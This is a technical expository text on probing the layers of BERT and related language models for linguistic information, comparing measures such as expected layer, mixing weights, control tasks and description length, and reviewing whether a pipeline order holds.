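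In edge probing, named entity recognition becomes entity typing, so the probe never has to detect a name or work out where it begins and ends. A comparison of two versions of BERT in the edge-probing paper suggests that this matters. BERT's developers recommend the version that distinguishes capital letters for named entity recognition, which is reasonable because capitals are a good clue to where English names begin and end. On the typing task, Tenney and colleagues found no difference between that version and the one that ignores capitals, and they reported all their results with the latter.

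The coreference probe also receives two mentions and predicts whether they refer to the same entity. It does not search the text for an antecedent, and its predictions need not form consistent clusters. For example, it may link A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Each example in this dataset is a single sentence, so the task would not include the link between "She" and "Marie Curie" in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She later worked at the University of Paris."

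The coreference task is also easier than a score of 91.4 might suggest. The edge-probing paper separately tests pronouns like "they" in the sentence about the city council and the demonstrators, where the grammar allows two answers and only the meaning shows which is right. On these, BERT-large reached an F1 of 61.4, with a margin of error of about six points, compared with 53.0 from the starting vectors. Tenney and colleagues did not include this test among the eight tasks they used to look for the pipeline.

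In the relation task, the two nouns are already chosen. A complete extraction system would have to find the entities first and then sort through all their possible pairs, most of which are usually unrelated. Edge probing therefore does not test whether a network contains the information needed to run a pipeline on raw text, and a network could do very well on all eight tasks without it.

### Two measures of depth

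Tenney and colleagues froze BERT and used two measures to find out at which depth each kind of information appears. One is the weighted average from ELMo. For each task, the probe's input for token *i* is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \operatorname{softmax}(a)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, with layer 0 standing for the starting vectors, and *L* is the number of layers. The probe learns one number $a^{(\ell)}$ for each layer, and the softmax function turns these into positive mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ that add up to 1. The factor $\gamma$ only scales the result. For BERT-large this adds 26 numbers to the probe. After training, a large weight on a layer suggests that the layer was useful for the task. The average layer under these weights is the centre of gravity:

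$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

The mixing weights belong to a probe that has every layer available, so they cannot show how early it would have got an example right. Testing each layer by itself has a different problem. Information may be spread over several layers, and a higher layer may lose some of what a lower one held. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained a series of cumulative probes. The first uses only layer 0, the next mixes layers 0 and 1, the one after that layers 0 to 2, and so on up to *L*. The differential score of a layer is the improvement from adding it:

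$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{F1}^{(\ell)} - \text{F1}^{(\ell-1)}$$

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these improvements:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

It is roughly the average layer at which an example becomes solvable, counting only examples that need at least one layer. This is approximate because an F1 score isn't a count of examples and because adding a layer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

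Consider an invented model with four layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 using layers up to this one | 60 | 75 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Differential score | – | 15 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The differential scores add up to 24, so the expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \times 15 + 2 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 4 \times 2}{24} = \frac{39}{24} = 1.625$$

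and the centre of gravity is

$$0 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.10 + 2 \times 0.20 + 3 \times 0.40 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2.7$$

The expected layer places the task at 1.6, while the mixing weights place the same task in the same model at 2.7. These results are consistent because they measure different things. The expected layer depends on when the score first improves. Layer 1 adds 15 of the 24 points, perhaps because many examples require only the neighbouring word as context. If layer 3 contains the same information in a cleaner form, the expected layer does not reflect that, since the cumulative score already includes those examples. The mixing weights come from a probe that has all five sets of vectors at once, so it will rely on layer 3 if the information there is cleaner or more complete.

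The two measures also use different data, since the probe learns its mixing weights from the training examples and the differential scores come from held-out examples. The expected layer leaves out the 60 points that the starting vectors already achieve, whereas the centre of gravity weights layer 0 like any other layer.

Both measures are averages, so they can fall among layers that contribute nothing. Suppose a task in a 24-layer model gains four points at layer 1, one point at layer 24 and nothing in between. Its expected layer is (4 + 24) / 5 = 5.6, although layers 5 and 6 contribute nothing. One point at layer 24 adds as much to the numerator as 24 points at layer 1, so small late improvements raise the expected layer a lot, especially for a task such as entity typing, where the layers add only about five points altogether.

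Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how concentrated the weights and the improvements were. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, which for the mixing weights is

$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} \log\big((L+1)\, s^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This is zero if all layers have the same weight and reaches its maximum, log(*L* + 1), if a single layer has all the weight. In the four-layer example it is about 0.19 with natural logarithms, out of a possible 1.61. The probe therefore draws on several layers, and a centre of gravity of 2.7 describes that task only loosely.

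### The order in BERT-large

On BERT-large, both measures gave the same general order, with part-of-speech information earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues noted that this agreed with the earlier finding by Peters and colleagues that phrases come before coreference. They saw the same pattern in BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and each task appeared at about the same relative depth as in the larger model.

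The measures agreed much less on where in the network this takes place. For many tasks, most of the improvement in F1 came in layers 1 to 7 of the 24, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shallow statistics that let a probe guess many examples, and said the hard ones become solvable only much later. Where the weights were highly concentrated, the largest ones tended to be at or just after the last layers that still improved the score. This would make sense if a probe with access to all layers gives the most weight to those where even the hard examples can be solved.

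Most tasks improve over the same early layers of BERT, and their order is based on averages. The results therefore don't support the idea that BERT finishes tagging parts of speech at one layer and starts on phrases at the next. In CoreNLP, by contrast, the tagger finishes before the parser begins.

Syntactic information was also easier to locate. The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for semantic tasks were generally spread over the network. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has difficulty representing the semantic categories or such information is inherently harder to locate. They described the study as exploratory and limited to one model, and wanted others to combine this kind of inspection with tests of how models behave. Other researchers have since reanalysed the results and repeated the experiments on other models and languages.

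### Names, coreference and relations

The three stages of information extraction came out very differently.

For entity types, BERT resolves many examples at layer 1. The remaining improvements form a long tail through the higher layers, and the mixing weights are only weakly concentrated in the high layers. This fits the scores in the table above. Some names need little context ("Warsaw" is nearly always a city), and one layer of context is enough for many of the others. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the tail might come from finer distinctions, such as whether a place name refers to the place or to an organisation based there. A single position for "NER" therefore averages over easy names resolved in the lower layers and difficult ones resolved higher up.

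This may be why the published order is not quite consistent. Tenney and colleagues put NER between parsing and semantic roles in the paper's abstract and on their conference poster. But they leave NER out of the order in the results section, which goes directly from dependencies to semantic roles, and out of the differently worded abstract on Google's research site. People who cite the paper usually know the order from the paper's abstract, but the paper's evidence for the position of NER is weaker than for the rest of that order.

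Relations do not appear in either version. Their mixing weights are close to uniform, and the examples that need context become solvable gradually, over nearly all the layers. Perfectly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 would put the centre of gravity at 12, the middle layer, so a value near 12 for relations would not mean that anything in particular happens there. Proto-roles show the same pattern. Because the relations tested hold between ordinary nouns, the study does not show where BERT represents facts such as a person's birthplace.

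Only coreference has a clear place in both versions of the order, at the end. This agrees with the classical systems, which also put it at or near the end. But CoreNLP's later pipeline extracts facts after coreference, and the BERT results give no position for relations that would allow a comparison. For information extraction, the only evidence for a pipeline order in BERT is that entity types come mostly early and coreference comes late.

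### "Toronto" and "China Today"

An order that holds on average may not hold in every sentence. Tenney and colleagues ran the cumulative probes for five tasks on sentences from OntoNotes and recorded how the predictions changed from layer to layer. For most annotations the prediction was right from the start, which made them uninteresting, so they used a heuristic to find ambiguous sentences. Two examples, both from BERT-base, became well known. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "toronto" is a sports team, and the other begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a television network. The text is in lower case because this version of BERT ignores capitals.

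The table shows the changes, with the layer ranges from the poster by Tenney and colleagues. NN stands for a common noun and NNP for a proper noun.

| Phrase | Task | Earlier label | Later label | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toronto | Semantic role | – | ARG1 (thing affected) | settled by 2–3 |
| toronto | Entity type | GPE (city) | ORG (team) | 3–7 |
| today | Part of speech | NN | NNP | 3–5 |
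| china today | Entity type | DATE | ORG | 4–5 |
| china today | Semantic role | ARGM-TMP (time) | ARG0 (doer) | from 6–9 |

At first the probe labels "toronto" as a city, the most likely guess from the word alone. By layer 2 or 3, the role probe has identified it as the thing that someone "smoked". The entity label changes to organisation only after that. The abstract places NER before semantic roles, but here the role is identified before the final entity label. A one-way pipeline could not revise an earlier label in this way, though the joint systems that scored entity types and relations together could.

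In the "china today" example, the early reading is that something happened in China today, so "today" is labeled as a common noun, a date and an indication of time. All three labels then change in pipeline order, with the part of speech changing first, the entity type shortly afterwards and the role last. Unlike in the classical design, a second set of answers replaces the first. The entity probe also has the advantage of receiving "china today" as an annotated span, whereas a name finder working on the raw sentence would first have to recognize that the two words belong together.

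Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT often revises low-level decisions based on higher-level information. The examples show that the predictions change, and that the role of "toronto" settles before its type, but not that the role *causes* the type to change. The words "smoked" and "playoffs" could lead to both labels separately, with the role needing fewer layers. The prediction at each depth also comes from a separately trained probe, so a change from one layer to the next may partly reflect a difference between probes. And since the sentences were selected for being ambiguous, they can't be used to estimate how common such revisions are.

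### A second study of BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion at the same conference with a different method. They trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base for ten tasks about whole sentences. The probe's input was the vector of a marker that BERT places at the start of the text. Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence, such as its length. Three are syntactic, such as detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Five count as semantic, including the tense of the main verb and whether its subject is singular or plural.

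They summed up the result as surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Accuracy was highest at layers 3 and 4 for the surface tasks, at layers 6, 7 and 9 for the syntactic ones, and at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12 for the semantic ones. The surface tasks are clearly lower, with an average of 3.5, but the syntactic and semantic tasks, which average 7.3 and 8.6, overlap a good deal. The best layer means little for some tasks, such as tense, where accuracy stays between 89.5 and 90.0 per cent from layer 5 to layer 12.

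Higher layers also lost information. Accuracy at predicting sentence length fell from 96.2 per cent at layer 3 to 69.5 at layer 12, 21 points below a BERT with random weights. Jawahar and colleagues thought training may lead the upper layers to store more complex features at the expense of simple ones. This is a reason to use cumulative probes for the pipeline comparison, since a probe on the top layer alone would miss what lower layers had computed.

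None of the ten tasks involves names, coreference or relations between entities, so the study supports a rough progression from form to meaning but gives no evidence about the order of the extraction stages. A further experiment by Jawahar and colleagues gives better evidence about why some things appear late. They hid a verb and had probes predict whether it was singular or plural. They sorted the sentences by the number of misleading nouns between subject and verb, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are", which is singular although the verb is plural. With no such noun, the subject was 1.5 tokens away on average, and accuracy was already 90.9 per cent at the first layer. With four, the average distance was 13.3 tokens, and first-layer accuracy fell to 20 per cent because the nearby nouns pointed to the wrong answer. The best result, at layer 9, was 48.9 per cent. Although the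 task and its two labels stayed the same, the sentences with distant subjects needed many more layers.

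## Does the order found in BERT survive closer checks?

In Jawahar and colleagues' experiment with hidden verbs, the same task needed more layers when the subject was further from the verb. The average layer for any task may therefore depend on how far apart the relevant words are in its test examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) raised this possibility in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They repeated the edge-probing experiment on BERT-base with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech, and confirmed the earlier measurements, but they questioned the explanation for the pipeline order. Tenney and colleagues had attributed the order to the nature of the tasks, with word-level tasks first, then grammar, then meaning. Slobodkin and colleagues suspected that it was partly due to distance.

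### Short and long examples

They measured distance as context length, the distance in tokens between the first and last tokens that a prediction concerns. "Warsaw" has a context length of 0 and "University of Paris" a length of 2. For a pair of spans, the count runs from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one, so the birthplace relation in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" has a length of 5.

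Slobodkin and colleagues first computed expected layers using only short examples. As they gradually added longer ones, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. Next they sorted each task's test examples by length into bins covering three lengths each (0 to 2, 3 to 5 and so on), with one last bin for the longest. Three was the narrowest width that left at least 1 per cent of the examples in every bin. They trained the probes on examples of all lengths and separated them by length only for testing, which saved a lot of computation.

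In every bin, dependencies had a lower expected layer than names. But when the group took only dependencies with a length of 9 or more and only names with a length of 3 to 5, dependencies came out higher. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 3 | 5 | 90% | 4.8 |
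| NER | 4 | 6 | 10% | 4.2 |

Parsing is one layer earlier than NER for both short examples (layer 3 versus 4) and long ones (layer 5 versus 6). But 90% of the parsing examples are long and 90% of the NER examples are short, so parsing's average layer is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8, while NER's is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2. Parsing therefore appears to come later than NER, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

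One remedy is to give both tasks the same mix of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues did this with the natural direct effect, a quantity from causal analysis. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ it is

$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big(E[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

Here $E[\ell \mid c, t]$ is the expected layer of task *t* for examples in length bin *c*, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of the first task's examples in that bin. With NER as the first task and parsing as the second, the invented numbers give 0.9 × (3 − 4) + 0.1 × (5 − 6) = −1, so parsing is one layer earlier overall, as it is within each bin.

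Among the real tasks, this correction widened one gap by 1.24 layers and narrowed another by 0.73 layers, or 86 per cent. The first gap grew more than 50-fold, but it must have been only about 0.025 layers originally, so the two tasks were practically level before the correction. The correction did, however, reverse the order of some pairs.

The formula is also slightly simplified because it weights each bin only by its number of examples. In a real test set, bins whose scores improve more across the layers have more influence on the expected layer. Suppose half the parsing examples are short, with an expected layer of 3 and a gain of 10 points, and half are long, with an expected layer of 5 and a gain of 20. The overall expected layer is then about (10 × 3 + 20 × 5) / 30 = 4.3, whereas the formula gives 4. This changes the size of the gaps, but a reversal is still possible.

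Slobodkin and colleagues then let the mix of lengths vary independently for each task and found 196 possible rankings of the seven tasks. One ranking is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, names, coreference and then proto-roles. A classical pipeline could hardly work in that order, because its relation extractor needs the names first.

However, seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so about 96 per cent of rankings remain impossible even with this much freedom. Many of the 196 possible rankings also require odd test sets, such as one in which every grammatical link spans nine tokens or more. The best-known reversal supports the order that Tenney and colleagues expected, because parsing comes before names when lengths are equal. Constituents and semantic roles also keep the expected order in every length bin, though they can swap places in the average.

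The evidence for placing coreference late is weaker. The gap between semantic roles and coreference ranges from clear to negligible depending on the mix of lengths, so much of coreference's late position may be due to distance. Distance is part of the task in ordinary text, since pronouns usually refer to something several words back. But a simple task with equally distant words might come just as late, so coreference's late average is weak evidence for a hierarchy running from simple to abstract.

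Context length is also a crude measure for names, because it depends only on the name's length. In the earlier example, "toronto" has a context length of 0, but recognising it as a team requires "smoked" or "playoffs". Names and dependencies with the same context length may therefore need different amounts of surrounding text.

### Checking the order with statistics

Tenney and colleagues judged the order by looking at their charts. Niu and colleagues calculated how closely each measure follows that order. They used Pearson's correlation *r*, which is 1 or −1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

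| Measure for each task | Correlation with pipeline order | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| How concentrated the improvements are | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The expected layer follows the order very closely, while the centre of gravity hardly follows it. But Niu and colleagues ranked all eight tasks, placing proto-roles seventh and relations eighth, although Tenney and colleagues had left those two out of their order. The mixing weights for these two tasks are nearly uniform, so ranking them last lowers the correlation for the centre of gravity and reveals little about the other six tasks.

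The last row of the table is more damaging to the pipeline reading, because it shows that the later a task comes in the pipeline, the more evenly its improvements spread over the layers. A task that improves by the same amount at each of BERT-large's 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, which is high for this model, where most tasks improve mainly in layers 1 to 7. So the expected layer could rise along the pipeline just because the later tasks' improvements are more spread out, even if none of those tasks is located later in the network. Niu and colleagues concluded that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running side by side through the whole network, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

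Their reading of the charts supports this, since the largest improvement comes within the first four layers for every task, and at layer 1 for six of the eight. The high averages of the later tasks therefore come from long tails of small improvements.

### Can one average layer numbers?

Niu and colleagues went further and called the expected layer a statistical fallacy, because layer numbers are ordinal data, which give an order but no distances. Places in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner finished a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up.

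Stretching the layer scale can change which task comes first. Suppose task A makes half of its improvement at layer 1 and half at layer 10, while task B makes all of its improvement at layer 6. Their expected layers are 5.5 and 6, so A comes first. If each layer above the sixth does twice as much processing as a lower one, it should count as two steps, which puts layer 10 at position 14. A's expected position is then 7.5, while B's is still 6, so B comes first.

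But some pairs keep their order however we stretch the scale. A task that makes half of its improvement at layer 1 and half at layer 5, for example, stays ahead of B because all of its improvement comes before B's. In general, the order of two tasks can't change if one task has always completed at least as large a share of its total improvement as the other, whichever layer we look at. The objection applies only to pairs that don't meet this condition. Averaging layers is also meaningful, because each layer is one processing step. It is reasonable to ask how many steps an example needs on average, so "fallacy" is too strong a word.

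Falling scores are a bigger problem for this average. Tenney and colleagues noted that adding a layer may interfere with the probe and lower its score, especially in the last one or two layers. The formula counts such a drop as a negative improvement and multiplies it by the layer number, which is high for those layers. If a task gains ten points at layer 1 and loses one at layer 24, its expected layer is (10 − 24) / 9, or about −1.6, which corresponds to no layer in the network. Real cases are milder, but a little noise in the top layers can still shift the average noticeably.

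Niu and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't use distances between layers. For each task, they ranked the 24 layers by improvement and compared the ranking with depth, using Kendall's tau. In its basic form, tau is the share of item pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Here a high value means the larger improvements tend to come at lower layers.

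| Task | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entity types | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

These values still correlate with the pipeline order (*r* = −0.793, *p* = 0.02), so the general trend holds on the critics' own measure. However, coreference now looks shallower than entity types and semantic roles. This matters for information extraction because coreference was the only one of its three stages with a clear position.

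I would not trust this result too far, though, because ranks ignore the size of the differences between layers. A layer that adds 0.02 points outranks one that adds 0.01, just as a layer that adds ten points outranks one that adds five. Many layers add very little, so noise probably determines much of the ranking. Niu and colleagues also had to work from unlabelled charts because the original study had not published the values. On this evidence, the positions of parts of speech at one end and relations at the other are fairly secure, but the order in between depends on the measure.

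### GridLoc

The same group reanalysed Jawahar and colleagues' ten sentence tasks. They numbered surface tasks 1, syntactic tasks 2 and semantic tasks 3, then calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between these numbers and the layer at which each task did best. Tau was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks, which confirms how much the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap. When they forced each task onto a different layer, tau was 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them.

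The weak correlation depends a lot on which tasks are labelled semantic. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that the tense and number tasks arguably belong to grammar. If we move tense, subject number and object number to the syntactic group and recalculate, the correlation rises from 0.269 to about 0.60. However, that leaves only two semantic tasks, which are too few to establish an order.

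Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which looks at token positions as well as layers:

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads all the hidden states in the sentence and gives every token a weight. The weighted sum is one vector for that layer.
2. The probe gives each layer's vector a weight and adds them up. It computes these weights afresh for every sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues learned one set per task.
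3. A classifier predicts the label from the result.

They trained it from 20 random starting points and recorded the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data, giving 600 results per task. Kendall's tau between the preferred layer and the pipeline order was 0.503 across all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

The preferred layer varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. It also varied between runs. On the task of detecting swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one starting point and 0.78 with another. The preferred tokens were much more stable and usually made linguistic sense, such as the verb for tense and the subject noun for subject number. On the parse-tree depth task, the probe concentrated on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and on nouns at layer 7.3. Niu and colleagues took this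 as a sign that information about parts of speech, a single pipeline stage, can be found at quite different depths.

The 600 results are weaker evidence than 600 independent results would be, because they cover the same ten tasks and successive passes within a run are similar. In the run that Niu and colleagues show, the weights did not settle until around the fifteenth pass, so the total may include many probes that had not finished training.

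GridLoc also relies on attention weights as evidence of where information is. These weights show which layers the probe learned to use, but the same information may be available at several layers, and the random starting point may determine which one the probe learns to use. That would explain some of the variation between runs. GridLoc is good evidence against a clean division between syntax and semantics, but it can't test the order of the extraction stages because its ten tasks include none of them.

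### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

So far we have treated a probe's high score as evidence that the hidden states contain a linguistic structure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether the probe might instead have only learned the task.

They answered with control tasks. For parts of speech, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Warsaw" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. No language model can have learned these arbitrary tags from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

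$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These are some results for the first layer of ELMo, the forerunner of BERT described above:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is barely better than the linear one on real tags, but it is very good at learning meaningless ones. Shrinking it to ten units hardly reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

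For grammatical links, Hewitt and Liang used an arbitrary control rule that attached each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, depending on the word. The large probe scored 92.3 on the real links and 93.0 on the arbitrary ones. The edge-probing classifier also has a hidden layer, so its high scores could partly reflect memorisation too, although comparing them with scores from BERT's starting vectors removes much of what a probe can memorise from the words alone.

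Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe there can rely more on memorized tags for individual words.

The same effect in BERT could make a task seem to be solved in early layers merely because those layers preserve the words better. The expected layer partly corrects for this by leaving out whatever a probe can already do with the starting vectors, but the centre of gravity does not.

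### Information that is always there

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be simple. They defined probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's prediction error gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. By this definition, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex it is, and they no longer need to distinguish between "the information is there" and "the probe learned the task".

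Under this definition, processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and loses none if every sentence gets its own distinct vectors, which is a mild assumption. BERT's vectors would then contain exactly as much information about the grammar as the sentence does. The same argument applies to each layer. The awkward result is that the vectors for the Curie text, taken together, would contain as much about whom "She" refers to at layer 1 as at layer 24.

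A probe that sees only the spans "She" and "Marie Curie" starts with vectors that contain no information about the rest of the text until attention adds it. In principle, a single layer could add all of it. A claim that coreference "appears" at a high layer must therefore mean that a probe can extract the answer more easily there, not that the network contains more information.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five. In some languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory and reflects the limited training data. BERT was ahead on dependency labels in every language, but by at most 12 per cent.

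That percentage understates BERT's contribution because it is a share of the total uncertainty. For English dependency labels, the total was 4.48 bits. Uncertainty fell to 1.00 bit with fastText, which represents words without context, and to 0.45 bits with BERT, so context removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained.

The group agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to random tags. A control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memory is an important part of knowing a language.

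*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, and applying a random control to the hidden states are equivalent ways of setting a baseline. Pimentel and colleagues themselves wanted future work to focus on ease of extraction, but they offered no way to measure it.

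### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020) used description length as a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the correct labels. The description length is the number of bits she needs to send Bob all the labels. If the labels follow from the hidden states by a simple rule, Bob can soon predict most of them, and Alice has little to send.

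In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are *K* possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

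Here *x* are the hidden states, *y* are the labels and *S* is the number of blocks. After block *i*, $t_i$ labels have been sent, and the probe $p_{\theta_i}$ is trained on them.

Suppose Alice has to send the types of 100 names, and there are four types. The first ten take two bits each, or 20 bits. If the probe then gives the correct type a probability of 0.5 for each of the next 30 names, these take one bit each. If it gives 0.8 for each of the last 60, they take 0.32 bits each, and the total is about 69 bits. Now suppose another layer's hidden states are harder to learn from, so the probe gives only 0.3 for the middle 30 names before reaching the same 0.8. The total is then about 91 bits. Comparing only final accuracy could miss this difference.

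Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo, with real and random part-of-speech tags:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real / random tags | Description length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At the first layer, accuracy on the random tags is only six points lower than on the real ones, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. With the starting vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, yet the real ones still take fewer bits. The results changed little across ten probe settings, so researchers don't have to search for a suitably weak probe.

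The real tags need fewer bits at the first layer than at the second. This supports Peters and colleagues' original finding that parts of speech are easier to read from the first layer, even though selectivity favours the second. Description length is more relevant to a claim about order because it measures how readily the labels follow from a layer's hidden states, whereas selectivity helps to judge how far a probe might be relying on memory. These experiments cover only parts of speech, so they can't settle where names or coreference belong in the order.

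### Newer syntactic probes have the same weaknesses

Control tasks are still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a standard check on probes, and researchers now adapt the idea to particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on two decoder models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether a hidden state from the model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model recover an answer when researchers insert that state elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where chance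 is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A similar control for context length would suit the pipeline question because it would show how much a probe can predict from distance alone.

Distance between words remains a problem in larger models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examined structural probes on one layer each of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. These probes look for a transformation of the hidden states that places words close together if they are close in the parse tree. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered the share of correct links by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

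The probes had evidently found some syntax, since word predictability had little effect on them and they did far better than a baseline using only distance. But most links in their training text are between neighbouring words, so the failures may come from the probes rather than the model. A task with many distant links could then seem to need more layers partly because its probe is worse at finding them, which is another reason to compare tasks at equal context lengths.

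Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with better probe scores also handle grammar better. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then checked whether each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. None of the probes was a statistically significant predictor of overall performance. The structural probe accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between models.

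Only one type of grammar, the agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to, showed a significant correlation. Agarwal and colleagues warned against relying on it, because a control probe trained on word meanings rather than syntax could also correlate strongly with a single grammar test. For several difficult tests, they also checked whether the probe found the specific link the test depended on, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success or failure at finding that link matched the model's success or failure at choosing the right sentence in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases, which is close to chance.

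These comparisons are between models rather than layers, so they don't contradict the order found in BERT. But they make it risky to treat a layer's probe score as a measure of how well the model handles grammar at that layer.

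## Does the same order appear in other languages and newer models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT and English text, as was typical of the field. *Holmes: A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* reviews more than 270 probing studies, which together tested only three models on more than a fifth of the tasks. An order that looks like a general property of language models could therefore be specific to BERT, to English or to both.

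### Dutch and multilingual BERT

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) was an early test in another language. It used edge probing to compare two 12-layer models on parts of speech, dependencies, names and coreference in Dutch text. The models were BERTje, a BERT trained only on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages. Each layer got two probes, one that read only that layer and a cumulative one like those used on the English BERT.

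Both models roughly followed the order found in English. The mixing weights for parts of speech and dependencies hardly changed when de Vries and colleagues switched to a second dataset from a different genre, so the curves do not depend much on the choice of test sentences. The weights also rose and fell smoothly from layer to layer, although the probe has no information about which layers are adjacent.

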